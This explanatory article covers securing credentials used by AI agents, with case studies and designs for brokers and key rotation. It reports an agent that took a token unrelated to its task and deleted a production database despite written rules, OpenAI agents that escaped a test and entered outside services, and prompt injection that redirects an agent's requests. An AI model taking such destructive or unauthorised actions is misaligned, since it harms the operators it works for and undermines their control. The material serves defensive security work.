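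The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume, which contained the production database, with a single request to Railway that took nine seconds.

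The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover anything. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then stepped in, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes, both men told ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway apparently recovered everything. Railway had off-site copies for disasters such as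 a data centre failure.

PocketOS had therefore not lost its data permanently, but for more than a day it could not recover it. Railway could, but neither Crane nor the Railway staff who first dealt with him seems to have known that, so the backup was little help to the customers waiting at the rental desk.

Crane blamed both vendors, Railway more than Cursor. Cursor had advertised protection against destructive actions, but its agent ignored written rules against them. Railway's API deleted production data without asking for confirmation, Railway stored backups in the same place as the original data, and its tokens, he wrote, gave full access to anyone who had one. Cooper's statement to ABC News emphasized the customer's role more. He described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, though he acknowledged that the agent had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked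 the usual delay. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane's post includes what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The confession does fit Crane's account that the agent acted despite written rules against destructive actions.

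The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover an entire account, one workspace or one project, down to a single environment. PocketOS had the broadest kind. He concedes that the website didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave too much access.

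Narrower tokens existed, as Abdelwahab says, but they might not have saved the database. He describes limits on where these tokens work, but not on what they can do there. A token for managing the live product's domains would have needed to work in production, where the database was. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. The closest option on Railway's list was a login method with detailed permissions, which Railway designed for outside apps.

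An inventory would have found the token, since it was in a file the agent could read. But if PocketOS had listed it as "for domains", nobody would have worried. PocketOS would have had to check Railway's documentation, or try a harmless request outside the token's purpose, to learn what it permitted.

Railway's most useful change was to delay deletions made through the route the agent used. These had taken effect at once, while customers who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The 48-hour delay now applies to both, and Railway has also delayed the deletion of backups. This would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane noticed within minutes. But 48 hours is short for a mistake that nobody notices, since a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon.

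Crane also asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. PocketOS had left a token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane's list of failures leaves out both, though his advice to other customers covers them.

### Secrets left in the open

PocketOS was unlucky, but a forgotten token in a file is not unusual. The best current counts come from companies that sell tools for finding such secrets and so have an incentive to report large numbers.

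Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public projects on GitHub, where developers store and share code. In July 2026 the company tested the credentials it had found, and 543,699 still worked, half of them after more than two years in public. GitGuardian reports 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024. GitGuardian counts every secret that developers added during the year, including those that may have stopped working since, while Truffle Security counts only credentials that still let it log in and were in the main version of a project. Truffle Security's number is therefore the better guide to how many exposed credentials still work.

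GitHub blocks many uploads that contain a secret, but only if it recognises the secret's format. Truffle Security found that 51.8% of the working credentials were of types that GitHub doesn't block by default, including database logins.

Agents add to the number of exposed secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the code changes that developers made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. It warns against blaming the tool alone, since a developer decides what to publish. Setup guides also contribute. GitGuardian notes that popular ones tell people to paste their API keys into MCP configuration files. It found 24,008 secrets in public files of this kind and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

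Owners often don't respond when told about a leak. From spring 2026 onwards, GitGuardian traced 3,913 dangerous leaks to 1,532 companies and contacted each company, usually reaching at least five people. Only 35% responded (Sugue, 2026, *GitGuardian launches programme to warn on leaked credentials*).

An agent with internet access can reach other people's secrets as well as its operator's. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that they had also entered four accounts at four other services. Lacsina reports in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* that exposed credentials gave them access to those accounts.

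No company can list every stranger's password, so the operator has to address this risk by limiting where the agent can connect. The operations agent needs to reach the database, the key management service, the secrets manager, the backup account, the support system, the certificate authority and the payment provider, but not the rest of the internet.

### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

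Many people who work with agents find restrictions like these frustrating. The Hacker News' *Secrets Sprawl Is an Identity Problem* (2026) acknowledges that a coding agent is little help if it can't read the whole project, especially if someone has to authorise every operation. Approving each step may take an engineer as much effort as doing the work.

The complaint is valid when approvals are constant. Suppose that in a year the operations agent looks up customer records 50,000 times, issues 2,000 refunds, renews the certificate 6 times and finds 10 secrets that look ready for deletion. A person who had to approve everything would get 52,016 requests, or about 142 a day, and would soon approve them without reading. If only deletions need approval, an engineer gets 10 requests a year and can check each one properly, while the agent does all its other work without waiting.

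Deletion and access changes cause the mistakes that are hardest to undo, and most jobs rarely need them, so restricting them does little to hinder an agent's work. Abdelwahab says Railway follows a similar principle in its own products, where destructive actions should be slow and recovery fast. Its built-in agent prepares destructive changes and leaves them for the user to review.

Restricting what an agent can read interferes more with its work. A support agent can't explain a double charge without seeing the customer's order history, and it is hard to predict which records the next ticket will require. The operator has to accept either some risk or a less useful agent. The operator can still restrict access by type of data, because an agent that needs every customer's orders doesn't need the payroll password.

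Strict rules also take time to write, and the example company has only two engineers. They could start with a narrow policy, read the log of refused requests each week and add the permissions that prove necessary. If the agent needs something unusual, such as access to a broken server at night, the engineer on duty can grant it for an hour. This is slower than giving the agent an administrator's account on the first day, but the engineers will know why each permission exists.

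The agent at PocketOS searched for another credential when the one it tried didn't work. If engineers tighten an agent's permissions but leave old, forgotten tokens within its reach, they may push it towards those tokens. They should remove the tokens first and give the agent an easy way to ask a person for access.

Crane told ABC News that he still uses AI every day and would be stupid not to. Few operators will choose to do without agents, so the useful comparison is between an agent with a broad token and one that does nearly the same work with a narrower token. In the refunds example, access rules can't fully protect the payment API key, because the agent has to read the key to use it. After that, no rule in the secrets manager can stop the agent from copying the key into a file, a message or a log.

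## Letting the agent use a secret without reading it

A secret begins to spread as soon as an agent reads it, even if nobody attacks the agent. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software normally sends it the whole session at each step. If the operations agent reads the payment API key at step 3 of a 40-step job, the key goes to the model's provider 37 times. The software usually saves the session in a transcript too, and the engineers may send copies to a monitoring service. Agents often also keep a record of past actions to consult later, as Kim and colleagues describe. If someone trains a model on the transcripts, the model may learn the key and output it to a stranger.

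Nobody can reliably delete all these copies, so the usual remedy is to replace the key. It is safer to keep the agent from ever reading the key.

### How secrets end up in saved sessions

Some leaks come from convenience features. Claude Code asks before it runs a command, but if a developer tells it not to ask again, it saves the command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. Some developers publish that file with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). The breakdown in InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds up to 2,282, with 1,122 secrets in the settings file and 1,160 elsewhere, including old versions of files and saved chat transcripts.

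An agent can also repeat the same mistake, since one that starts each session afresh won't remember earlier warnings. Udinmwen reports that the coding agent that leaked live passwords after its configuration file went missing had read entire configuration files over ten sessions and exposed production passwords and HR tokens.

Software can redact secrets, but it has to do so before it saves anything. Foma (2026), a blog note by an AI agent and so a source to treat with some caution, describes a failure in an agent program called Hermes. When a request failed, Hermes saved a full copy for debugging, including the live token. Its export tool left out the files where people expect to find secrets but included these copies. Hermes now masks the token before writing the file, but this doesn't remove tokens from files already on disk. Redaction by pattern also misses any secret whose format the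 software doesn't recognise.

### Cursor and Fireworks

In October 2026, an attacker used credentials from saved agent sessions to get into several systems at Cursor, the company whose coding tool deleted PocketOS's data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. The key opened a read-only storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied data from the storage area.
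2. The data included records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. A few records contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker reached online tools that Cursor used. These contained archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, some of which customers had sent to the support team.
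4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in the 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

Fireworks had two breaches in October, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Thieves took secrets in the first and customer datasets in the second. They also stole chats from less than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for shared documents. The chats contained no results from the agent's tools, but people may have typed secrets into them, so Notion tells affected customers in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) to replace any password or key they pasted there.

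Cursor says less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. That was enough for the attacker, because each credential could lead to a place with more of them, as in the example company's inventory. Making the storage read-only didn't help, since the attacker only needed to read. At least some of the credentials still worked when they should have been too old to use, probably ten months or more after an agent had read them.

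Cursor replaced every exposed credential of its own that it found, then replaced all the others in use across its internal systems as a precaution. It also expanded its scanning for stored secrets and, where possible, limited which networks its credentials work from. If the scanner misses a secret, the network limit is the more useful of these two changes.

### A refund through a broker

A broker is a program between the agent and a service that adds the credential to a request, so that the agent never sees it. Suppose the operations agent has to refund $40 to the customer who was charged twice. It sends the broker this request:

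```
POST /refunds
Authorization: (the agent's own token, valid for 15 minutes)
{ "charge": "8841", "amount": "40.00" }
```

The broker then does the following:

1. It checks the agent's token and looks up what this agent may do.
2. It checks the request against its rules, for example that the refund is under $200 and that nobody has already refunded this charge.
3. It gets the payment API key from the secrets manager, using its own identity.
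4. It replaces the agent's token with the payment key and sends the request to the payment provider over an encrypted connection.
5. It records the result, removes anything secret from the provider's reply, and passes the rest to the agent.

| Party | Sees the payment key | Sees the refund | Knows which agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its model's provider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saved transcript | No | Yes | Yes |
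| Broker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secrets manager | Yes | No | No, only that the broker wanted the key |
| Payment provider | Yes | Yes | No, only that the company sent the request |

The engineers can now remove the agent's permission to read the payment key, which reduces the inventory from three secrets to two. They also need to keep the broker's log, because the payment provider's log can't show which agent asked for a refund.

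Small mistakes in the setup can still expose the key. If the agent can choose where the broker sends a request, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it choose the attacker's server, and the broker will deliver the key there. Engineers should therefore tie each key to one address and stop the broker from following redirects to any other. They should also check replies for the key, because some services include the original request, including the key, in their error messages.

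The broker should also run on a different machine from the agent, or at least under an account the agent can't control. Otherwise the agent could read the key from the broker's files or memory. Even a program that only the agent is supposed to reach needs to check who is calling. Until 31 March 2026, a malicious web page open in a Cursor cloud agent's browser could connect to a service that required no login inside the agent's isolated environment. An attacker could then run code there and read the session's files, credentials and GitHub tokens, according to *CVE-2026-61613* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

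Zhou and Zhang describe two proposals for stricter brokers. MiniScope passes on the agent's requests during a single session without giving the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, a person approves a precise description of an operation, and the program that holds the secret then carries out only the operation that matches.

### Keys that stay in a service or a chip

A broker still has to handle the payment key, because the provider expects to receive it. Some keys never need to travel at all.

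A key management service can sign for the agent. For example, an agent that publishes a company's software updates can send the service a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the update, and get back a signature. The private key stays inside the service, so nobody can steal it from the agent. But the service can't determine from the hash whether the update is the one the engineers tested or one with malicious code in it. To guard against this, another program has to examine the update and then request the signature itself.

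Decryption is harder to handle because an agent that asks the service to unwrap a data key can read that key. If one data key protects the whole customer database, anyone who gets both a transcript containing the key and a copy of the database can read every customer's records. The engineers can avoid this by having a separate program decrypt the data and send the agent only the record it asked for. They could also give each customer a separate data key, so that one leaked key opens only one customer's records. With either approach, the record still ends up in the transcript.

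A private key can also stay in hardware on the agent's own machine, such as the security chip in a laptop. To log in, the agent's software asks the service for a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the service checks the signature with the public key it has on file. A thief who copies every file on the machine doesn't get the private key, so they can't use it to log in from elsewhere. Passkeys, which many people use in place of passwords, work much the same way.

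The service has to accept such a signature, and most services that agents use don't. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. For now, most operators will need a broker for at least some services.

### Agent Authenticator and AgentKernel

Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposes Agent Authenticator, a version of passkeys for agents. An ordinary passkey requires a person to touch a sensor or enter a PIN each time, which doesn't work for an agent running unattended. In Ganesan's design, a separate program on the agent's machine controls a hardware-protected key for each combination of agent and service. The agent can ask this program to sign but can't read the keys.

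Before any key works, a named person has to sign a mandate with their passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Routine requests then go through without interrupting anyone. For an action that needs fresh approval, the program sends a summary to the person's phone. Their approval covers that exact action once, so approval for one refund can't be reused for a larger one. The software that runs the agent, not the model, reads the service's address from the live connection and supplies it, so a prompt injection can't get a signature that works at a different service.

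Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one of the three, the Nx attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, sometimes by running the AI tools installed there to search for them. The design would have left no credentials on disk to collect. These judgements are untested because no full version of the design exists yet. Ganesan also concedes a weakness on ordinary computers, where the chip prevents anyone from copying a key but usually can't identify which program requested a signature. Software has to check that instead, and someone with administrator rights can defeat the check. For services that accept only old-style tokens, the design uses a broker instead.

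*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and puts a layer of security software, the kernel, around everything the agent does. The kernel holds the agent's private key and signs on request. It can keep the key in an enclave or in an ordinary file, though a file gives much weaker protection against someone who takes over the machine. For each agent, a central registry signs an identity card that names the agent's developer, code, operator and place of use.

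The kernel lets an agent do only what the developer, the operator and the current context all permit, so a careless rule in one can't grant more than the other two allow. Before a tool starts, the kernel also has the operating system limit which files and network addresses the tool, and any program it launches, can reach. People are less involved than in Ganesan's design. Fixed rules decide most requests, and a language model reviews ambiguous or high-impact ones and may ask a person to confirm. An operator who wants a person to approve every large refund needs a fixed rule for that, because the model may not ask.

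The security case for AgentKernel so far rests on an argument about its architecture. Zou and colleagues left formal proofs to later work and compared AgentKernel with other systems by reading public documentation and code. Its limits on tools depend on a Linux feature with little support on Windows and macOS. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge an identity for any agent.

Both designs would substantially change how agents log in, but an operator can get much of the benefit today with a broker on a separate machine, short-lived tokens and a fixed list of allowed actions.

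### Harmful requests that the rules allow

Hiding a key doesn't stop a misled agent from using it. If a prompt injection gets the agent to request a $190 refund, the broker will approve it because it is under the $200 limit, without checking whether the customer is owed the money. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker who steers the agent can still misuse any service the mandate permits.

The broker can, however, limit the damage. If it allows r refunds a day of up to L each, and someone notices the problem after d days, the company can lose at most L × r × d. The example company issues about 2,000 refunds a year, or between five and six a day, so a limit of 15 a day would rarely block a legitimate refund. With a limit of $200 per refund, the company could lose up to $3,000 a day, or $21,000 if the finance manager checks the accounts once a week. Daily checks would keep the maximum loss at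 $3,000, so quick detection matters as much as a tight limit.

Rules about the charge itself protect even more. The broker could allow a refund only to the card that paid, only once, and never for more than the original amount. An attacker would then have to be a real customer and could recover only what they had spent. This works because the broker can check the request against the payment system's records. A request to email a customer's order history is much harder to check, since the same email could be a legitimate reply or a leak.

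The broker should wait for a person's approval before taking an action that nobody can undo. For a payment, the finance manager should see the amount and recipient from the request the broker is about to send, not from the agent's description, because a misled agent could describe the request wrongly. Some credentials should be kept out of the broker. If the company needs the domain registrar token only once a year, an engineer can log in and do the job by hand.

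### When the broker itself fails

A broker that serves every agent has access to every key they use, which makes it an obvious target. Secrets managers are targets for the same reason. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Cyata disclosed 14 flaws in two widely used ones, nine in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk Conjur. Some let attackers get past login checks, and others let them run their own code on the server. In Conjur, someone with no password or token could combine several flaws to take over the server. Both companies released fixes.

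Even with these flaws, keeping keys in a secrets manager is safer than giving them to agents. Keys in transcripts and configuration files are easier to steal, and a team can patch one server faster than it can find hundreds of scattered copies. The engineers should still install updates promptly and let only the broker connect to the secrets manager, so that an attacker who controls the agent can't reach it directly to exploit a flaw. In the example, the agent saves certificate keys directly to the secrets manager, so the engineers would have to send those through the broker too.

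Separate brokers limit what one break-in exposes. Similar separation helped Cursor, which ships its product from a different code hosting system than the one the attacker entered. Cursor reports that the attacker never reached that system and that no release signing keys leaked. A company with two engineers can't look after ten brokers, but it could run one for payments and another for everything else. The two should have different administrator logins so that one stolen login can't open both.

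Each extra component also makes an outage more likely. Suppose the broker, the secrets manager and the payment provider each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The agent needs all three to issue refunds, so it can do so 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time. That is about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 if the agent called the provider directly with its own key. The broker can keep working through a short failure of the secrets manager if it holds the payment key in memory, but then a thief who breaks into the broker could steal the key.

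A few more hours without automatic refunds would do most companies little harm. The greater danger is that an engineer pastes the payment key into the agent's configuration during an outage to get refunds working again, and forgets to remove it. The finance manager should be able to issue urgent refunds on the provider's website, so that nobody needs to give the agent the key.

A broker can keep an existing key away from the agent, but it can't hide a key that the agent makes itself, such as the private key for a new web certificate.

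## Letting an agent create and rotate keys

The operations agent makes a new private key each time it renews the company's web certificate. An engineer could do this by hand a few times a year, but certificates will soon expire much more often.

### Why people can't keep up

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group of companies that issue web certificates and companies that make browsers. In April 2025 it voted to shorten the life of every public web certificate in stages, which Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, lists by date of issue:

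| Issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

After checking that someone controls a domain, issuers may reuse the result for only 200 days, as the CA/Browser Forum (2026) noted in July. That limit will fall to 10 days.

A company with 1,000 certificates needs at least about 917 renewals a year under the old 398-day limit (1,000 × 365/398) and about 7,770 under the final 47-day limit (1,000 × 365/47). If 0.1% of renewals fail, failures rise from about 1 a year to about 8.

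These figures assume that the company renews on the last possible day, which would be reckless. Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the change, explains in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* (2024) that he chose 47 days over 45 to leave some slack. Issuers can then offer 45-day certificates, and owners can renew them on day 30, after the customary two-thirds of the lifetime. At that rate, the company would have about 12,170 renewals and 12 failures a year, but it would have 15 days to try again after each failure. A website goes down only if nobody notices in that time, so the company needs an alert for failed renewals.

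The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) justifies shorter certificate lifetimes partly on the grounds that the facts in a certificate become less reliable with age. Browsers also can't dependably find out whether an issuer has cancelled a certificate, but they do enforce expiry dates. Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to replace a weak algorithm quickly. All four browser makers and 25 of the 30 issuers voted in favour, and the other five issuers abstained. One of those five, the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, feared that sites without automation might go back to unencrypted connections, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Some small sites may do so, but issuers already have to cancel certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, so a site that takes weeks to replace a certificate already risks a sudden outage.

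A new certificate doesn't always come with a new key, since renewal software can reuse the old key pair. Engineers should turn that option off, or a thief who copied the key can keep using it after every renewal.

Attackers have become faster too. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's AI agent searched GitHub, found a leaked secret and logged in with it. Five minutes after starting the search, it was copying data from a store of keys. Scheduled rotation is too slow to stop such an attack. AWS lets customers rotate a stored secret as often as every four hours, which would still leave a thief two hours on average. A fresh leak calls for emergency cancellation, because rotation mainly protects against older leaks, such as a password in last year's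 transcript.

### When a whole algorithm has to go

Sometimes a company must replace many keys at once. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a new key of the same type would be no safer, and the owner has to change the algorithm as well.

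The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They describe no immediate threat to the public, and their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

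An operator can't tell from this which of its keys are weak. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) summarises the US National Security Agency's advice of 2 December, which includes listing the public-key algorithms in use and dealing with equipment that nobody can update. The agency wrote the advice for national security systems, but any company that wants to switch to quantum-resistant encryption needs the same list.

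The new algorithms may not stay secure forever either. Otto also reports that Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. That research is unrelated to the weaknesses announced on 5 December. Operators should therefore make algorithms easy to replace, for instance by setting the choice in one place instead of in dozens of programs.

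### Replacing a password without an outage

Suppose the example company's website logs in to the customer database with a password, A, and the engineers want to replace it with a new one, B. A safe rotation works as follows:

1. Create B and store it.
2. Install B in the database.
3. Test that B works.
4. Switch the website to B.
5. Keep A until nothing uses it, then cancel it.

AWS's secrets manager runs the first four steps through a small program called a rotation function, which AWS's *Lambda rotation functions* describes. It labels each version of the secret AWSPENDING, AWSCURRENT or AWSPREVIOUS, so that other programs can ask for the current one. In the simplest arrangement, the database accepts only one password per account. The effect of stopping early then depends on the step:

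| Last step completed | Labels | Database accepts | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| createSecret stores B | A current, B pending | A | Nothing yet, but AWS refuses later rotations |
| setSecret installs B | A current, B pending | B | The website fetches A and can't log in |
| testSecret tries B | A current, B pending | B | The website is still locked out |
| finishSecret moves the labels | B current, A previous | B | Programs that saved a copy of A can't log in |

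If the rotation stops after the first step, the failure is easy to miss because the website keeps working while its password gets older. A failure after the second step can also go unnoticed for a while, since open connections may continue until the website restarts.

The order of the first two steps matters most. AWS saves the new password before changing it in the database, so someone can resume an interrupted rotation where it stopped. If an agent changed the database password first and crashed before saving it, the website would be locked out and the new password would be lost, or present only in a transcript.

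Repairing a failed rotation can make the problem worse. AWS advises checking which versions of the password still work and, if rotation keeps failing, clearing the pending label and trying again. If an agent skips the check and clears the label after the second step, no label identifies B as the working password. The next attempt would create a third password, C, then try to log in with C, A and the password before A. All three would fail, and someone with the database administrator's login would have to reset the account.

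Before it installs B, a rotation function should confirm that A works and that both versions belong to the same account on the same server. Without these checks, an attacker who could edit the stored secret might get the function to change a different account's password. AWS's templates test a password only by trying to read data, so a password that can read orders but not save them would pass. According to AWS's *RotateSecret*, engineers can test a new setup without rotating the secret, but they must set this explicitly because the command rotates the secret immediately by default.

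Alternating between two database accounts avoids the lockout. The function changes the idle account's password, tests it, and then points the website to that account. If the function stops halfway, the website keeps using the other account. However, AWS requires customers to store a database superuser's login for this method, and that login is far more powerful than the password being replaced. Each password also works for two rotation periods instead of one, because its account stays active until its next turn. With monthly rotation, a stolen password could work for up to two months.

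Many services accept two API keys at once, which makes the switch easy but leaves the fifth step to the customer. The example company skipped that step, so its old payment API key still works.

### Why old decryption keys have to stay

The owner of a password no longer needs the old one once every program has the new one, but an old decryption key may still be the only way to read last year's files. *Re-Keying for Decryption*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, gives two choices. The company can decrypt the old data and encrypt it again under the new key, which makes sense if something has gone wrong with the old key. Otherwise, it can leave the data alone and keep the old key only for reading it.

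Key rotation requires keeping more old keys than people expect. If the example company changes its backup key every month and keeps each backup for a year, it needs about 13 keys at any time, the current one and the 12 before it. It can delete January's key only after every January backup has expired or been re-encrypted with another key. Before deleting anything, the engineers should restore data from the re-encrypted copy and compare it with the original.

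AWS's key management service can automatically rotate the keys it generates. It encrypts new data with the latest version of a key and, according to AWS, keeps every earlier version until someone deletes the whole key, so an agent can turn on this rotation with little risk of losing data.

An agent's mistake can do more harm under two other arrangements. If engineers replace one key with a separate new one, they must keep the original enabled, according to AWS's *Rotate keys manually*. AWS also warns that a key with customer-supplied material stops working entirely as soon as any version of that material expires or is deleted. An agent that deleted the oldest version would therefore block access to recent data as well as old files.

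In envelope encryption, rotating the wrapping key leaves the data keys unchanged. AWS re:Post's *Will master key in KMS gets rotated*, a forum answer, points out that this rotation does not protect data if its data key has been stolen. If the operations agent's transcript exposes a data key, the engineers have to re-encrypt the data under a new one.

### Storm-0558

A signing key has the opposite problem, because an old one is dangerous for as long as systems trust it. In May 2023, hackers broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts using a signing key Microsoft had created in 2016. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links it to the Chinese government.

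Microsoft used the key to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. It replaced such keys by hand, and not often. It meant to retire this one in March 2021, but after a major cloud outage that year, which it linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no alerts for the age of active keys. Microsoft already rotated keys automatically in its system for business customers and planned to extend this to consumer accounts, but had not done so.

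With the stolen key, Storm-0558 could sign tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine. The tokens should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made them work for business and government mailboxes too. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June, in a detailed log it paid extra for.

The board, a US government panel, found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished automating rotation, or set up alerts for old keys. Manual rotation could therefore have worked, but it failed because Microsoft could easily stop doing it and nothing made the company resume.

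Rotation might not have kept the hackers out, however. Microsoft investigated 46 theories and still doesn't know how or when they got the key. It suspects an intrusion in 2021 but has no evidence that the hackers took the key then. If they did, retiring the key on time or even a year late would have made it useless by 2023. But if they had a lasting way to steal keys, they could have taken the replacement too.

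Microsoft's decision to pause rotation in 2021 is understandable, since rotation had just caused an outage, and an automatic system can spread a mistake faster than a person can. But the pause was indefinite, and it replaced the visible risk of outages with the risk of old keys staying in use, which nobody was monitoring. An operator can reduce the risk of outages by rotating a few keys before the rest. To keep old keys from being forgotten, each pause should have an end date, a named person responsible for it, and an alert if the date passes. An agent should not be able to pause rotation by itself, because switching it off is an obvious quick fix for the next outage.

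The board recommends rotating keys automatically, for example monthly, and monitoring the rotation system. It also recommends logging all access to such keys and keeping the logs for at least two years after a key expires. Microsoft had no logs that could show how this key was stolen.

### Credentials made for a single request

Rotation shortens the time a stolen credential is useful. Another approach is to create a separate credential for each request, so that a stolen one is almost useless.

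The board describes how AWS does this. Each user or role has its own secret key, but the user's software never sends it. Instead, the software derives a narrower signing key from it and signs each request. In simplified form:

signature = HMAC(derived key, request)

A thief who intercepts a signed request to read one file can at most repeat that request, because changing it to delete the file would require a new signature. The original secret key isn't sent with every request, but it still exists on the user's side and must be protected and rotated.

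Where it can, Google instead gives each credential a unique number and records it in a database when issuing it. When someone presents a credential, Google checks the database to confirm that it issued it. This check would have blocked Storm-0558's tokens, which had valid signatures but which Microsoft had never issued. The method requires a database lookup on each use, and the board notes that it can't protect outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

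Some secrets managers can also create a temporary database account for each job. The operations agent could get an account that can read only one table and expires after ten minutes. Nobody would need to rotate that account's password, but the secrets manager needs a permanent login to create the account, and that login belongs on the rotation schedule.

None of this works for decryption keys, which have to last as long as the data.

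### Generating and registering a key

A language model should never invent a password or key itself, because it writes text that is likely given what it has read, and a good secret has to be unpredictable. A random password of n characters from a set of c has n × log₂ c bits of randomness, and an attacker has to try about half of the possible values on average to guess it. For 20 letters and digits, that is 20 × log₂ 62 ≈ 119 bits, or more than 10³⁵ guesses. If a model usually picked from a million familiar patterns, an attacker could guess its password in about 500,000 tries, even if it looked just as complicated. The password would also appear in the transcript. AWS's rotation function calls a random password generator, and an agent should do the same, preferably through a program that stores the result without showing it to the model.

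Every new key also needs an entry in a register before anyone uses it. NIST includes inventories of keys and certificates in its current guide to key management. For a new backup key, an entry might look like this:

```
Name:            backups-2026-12
Type:            decryption key, AES-256
Purpose:         nightly database backups only
Owner:           the engineer responsible for backups
Created by:      operations agent, 6 December 2026
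Location:        key management service
Replace by:      6 January 2027
Needed until:    no backup depends on it
Recovery copy:   where it is and who can use it
```

Each key's owner has to be a person, because an agent can't be held accountable for a missing key. Each key's purpose should be narrow, and Encryption Consulting, which sells key management services, recommends a separate key for each purpose. This also makes it easier to work out what deleting a key would destroy. The key register should contain no secret values, but it still needs protection because a cleanup program might delete a key that an agent wrongly marked as no longer needed.

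An agent may forget or ignore an instruction to register keys, so the engineers can make one program the normal way to create keys and have it reject any request that doesn't name an owner and a purpose. The backup account could also reject files that don't use a registered key. The agent's improvised backup key would then have failed with an error message on the first night, instead of working unnoticed for weeks.

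### Which decisions need a model

Most rotation doesn't need an AI model. AWS's rotation functions run on a schedule and follow the same steps each time. For the example company's web certificate, a fixed renewal program on the web server can create the key pair there, request the certificate and install it, so the private key would never reach the agent or its transcripts.

If an agent handled each of the 12,170 renewals itself and got each of five steps right 99.9% of the time, it would make a mistake in 12,170 × (1 − 0.999⁵) ≈ 61 of them. A fixed program can also have faults, but it repeats them, so a test on a few certificates is good evidence of how it will handle the rest. However, a fault that the test misses could affect all 1,000 certificates, which is another reason to start with a few.

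A model is more useful where the work is irregular:

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Replace a key at its age limit | Fixed program |
| Switch to a new key after it passes the test | Fixed program |
| Find every program that uses an old key | Agent, with an engineer checking the list |
| Write a rotation function for an unusual service | Agent drafts it, an engineer reviews it |
| Find out why a rotation failed | Agent |
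| Rotate early after a suspected leak | Agent, within limits |
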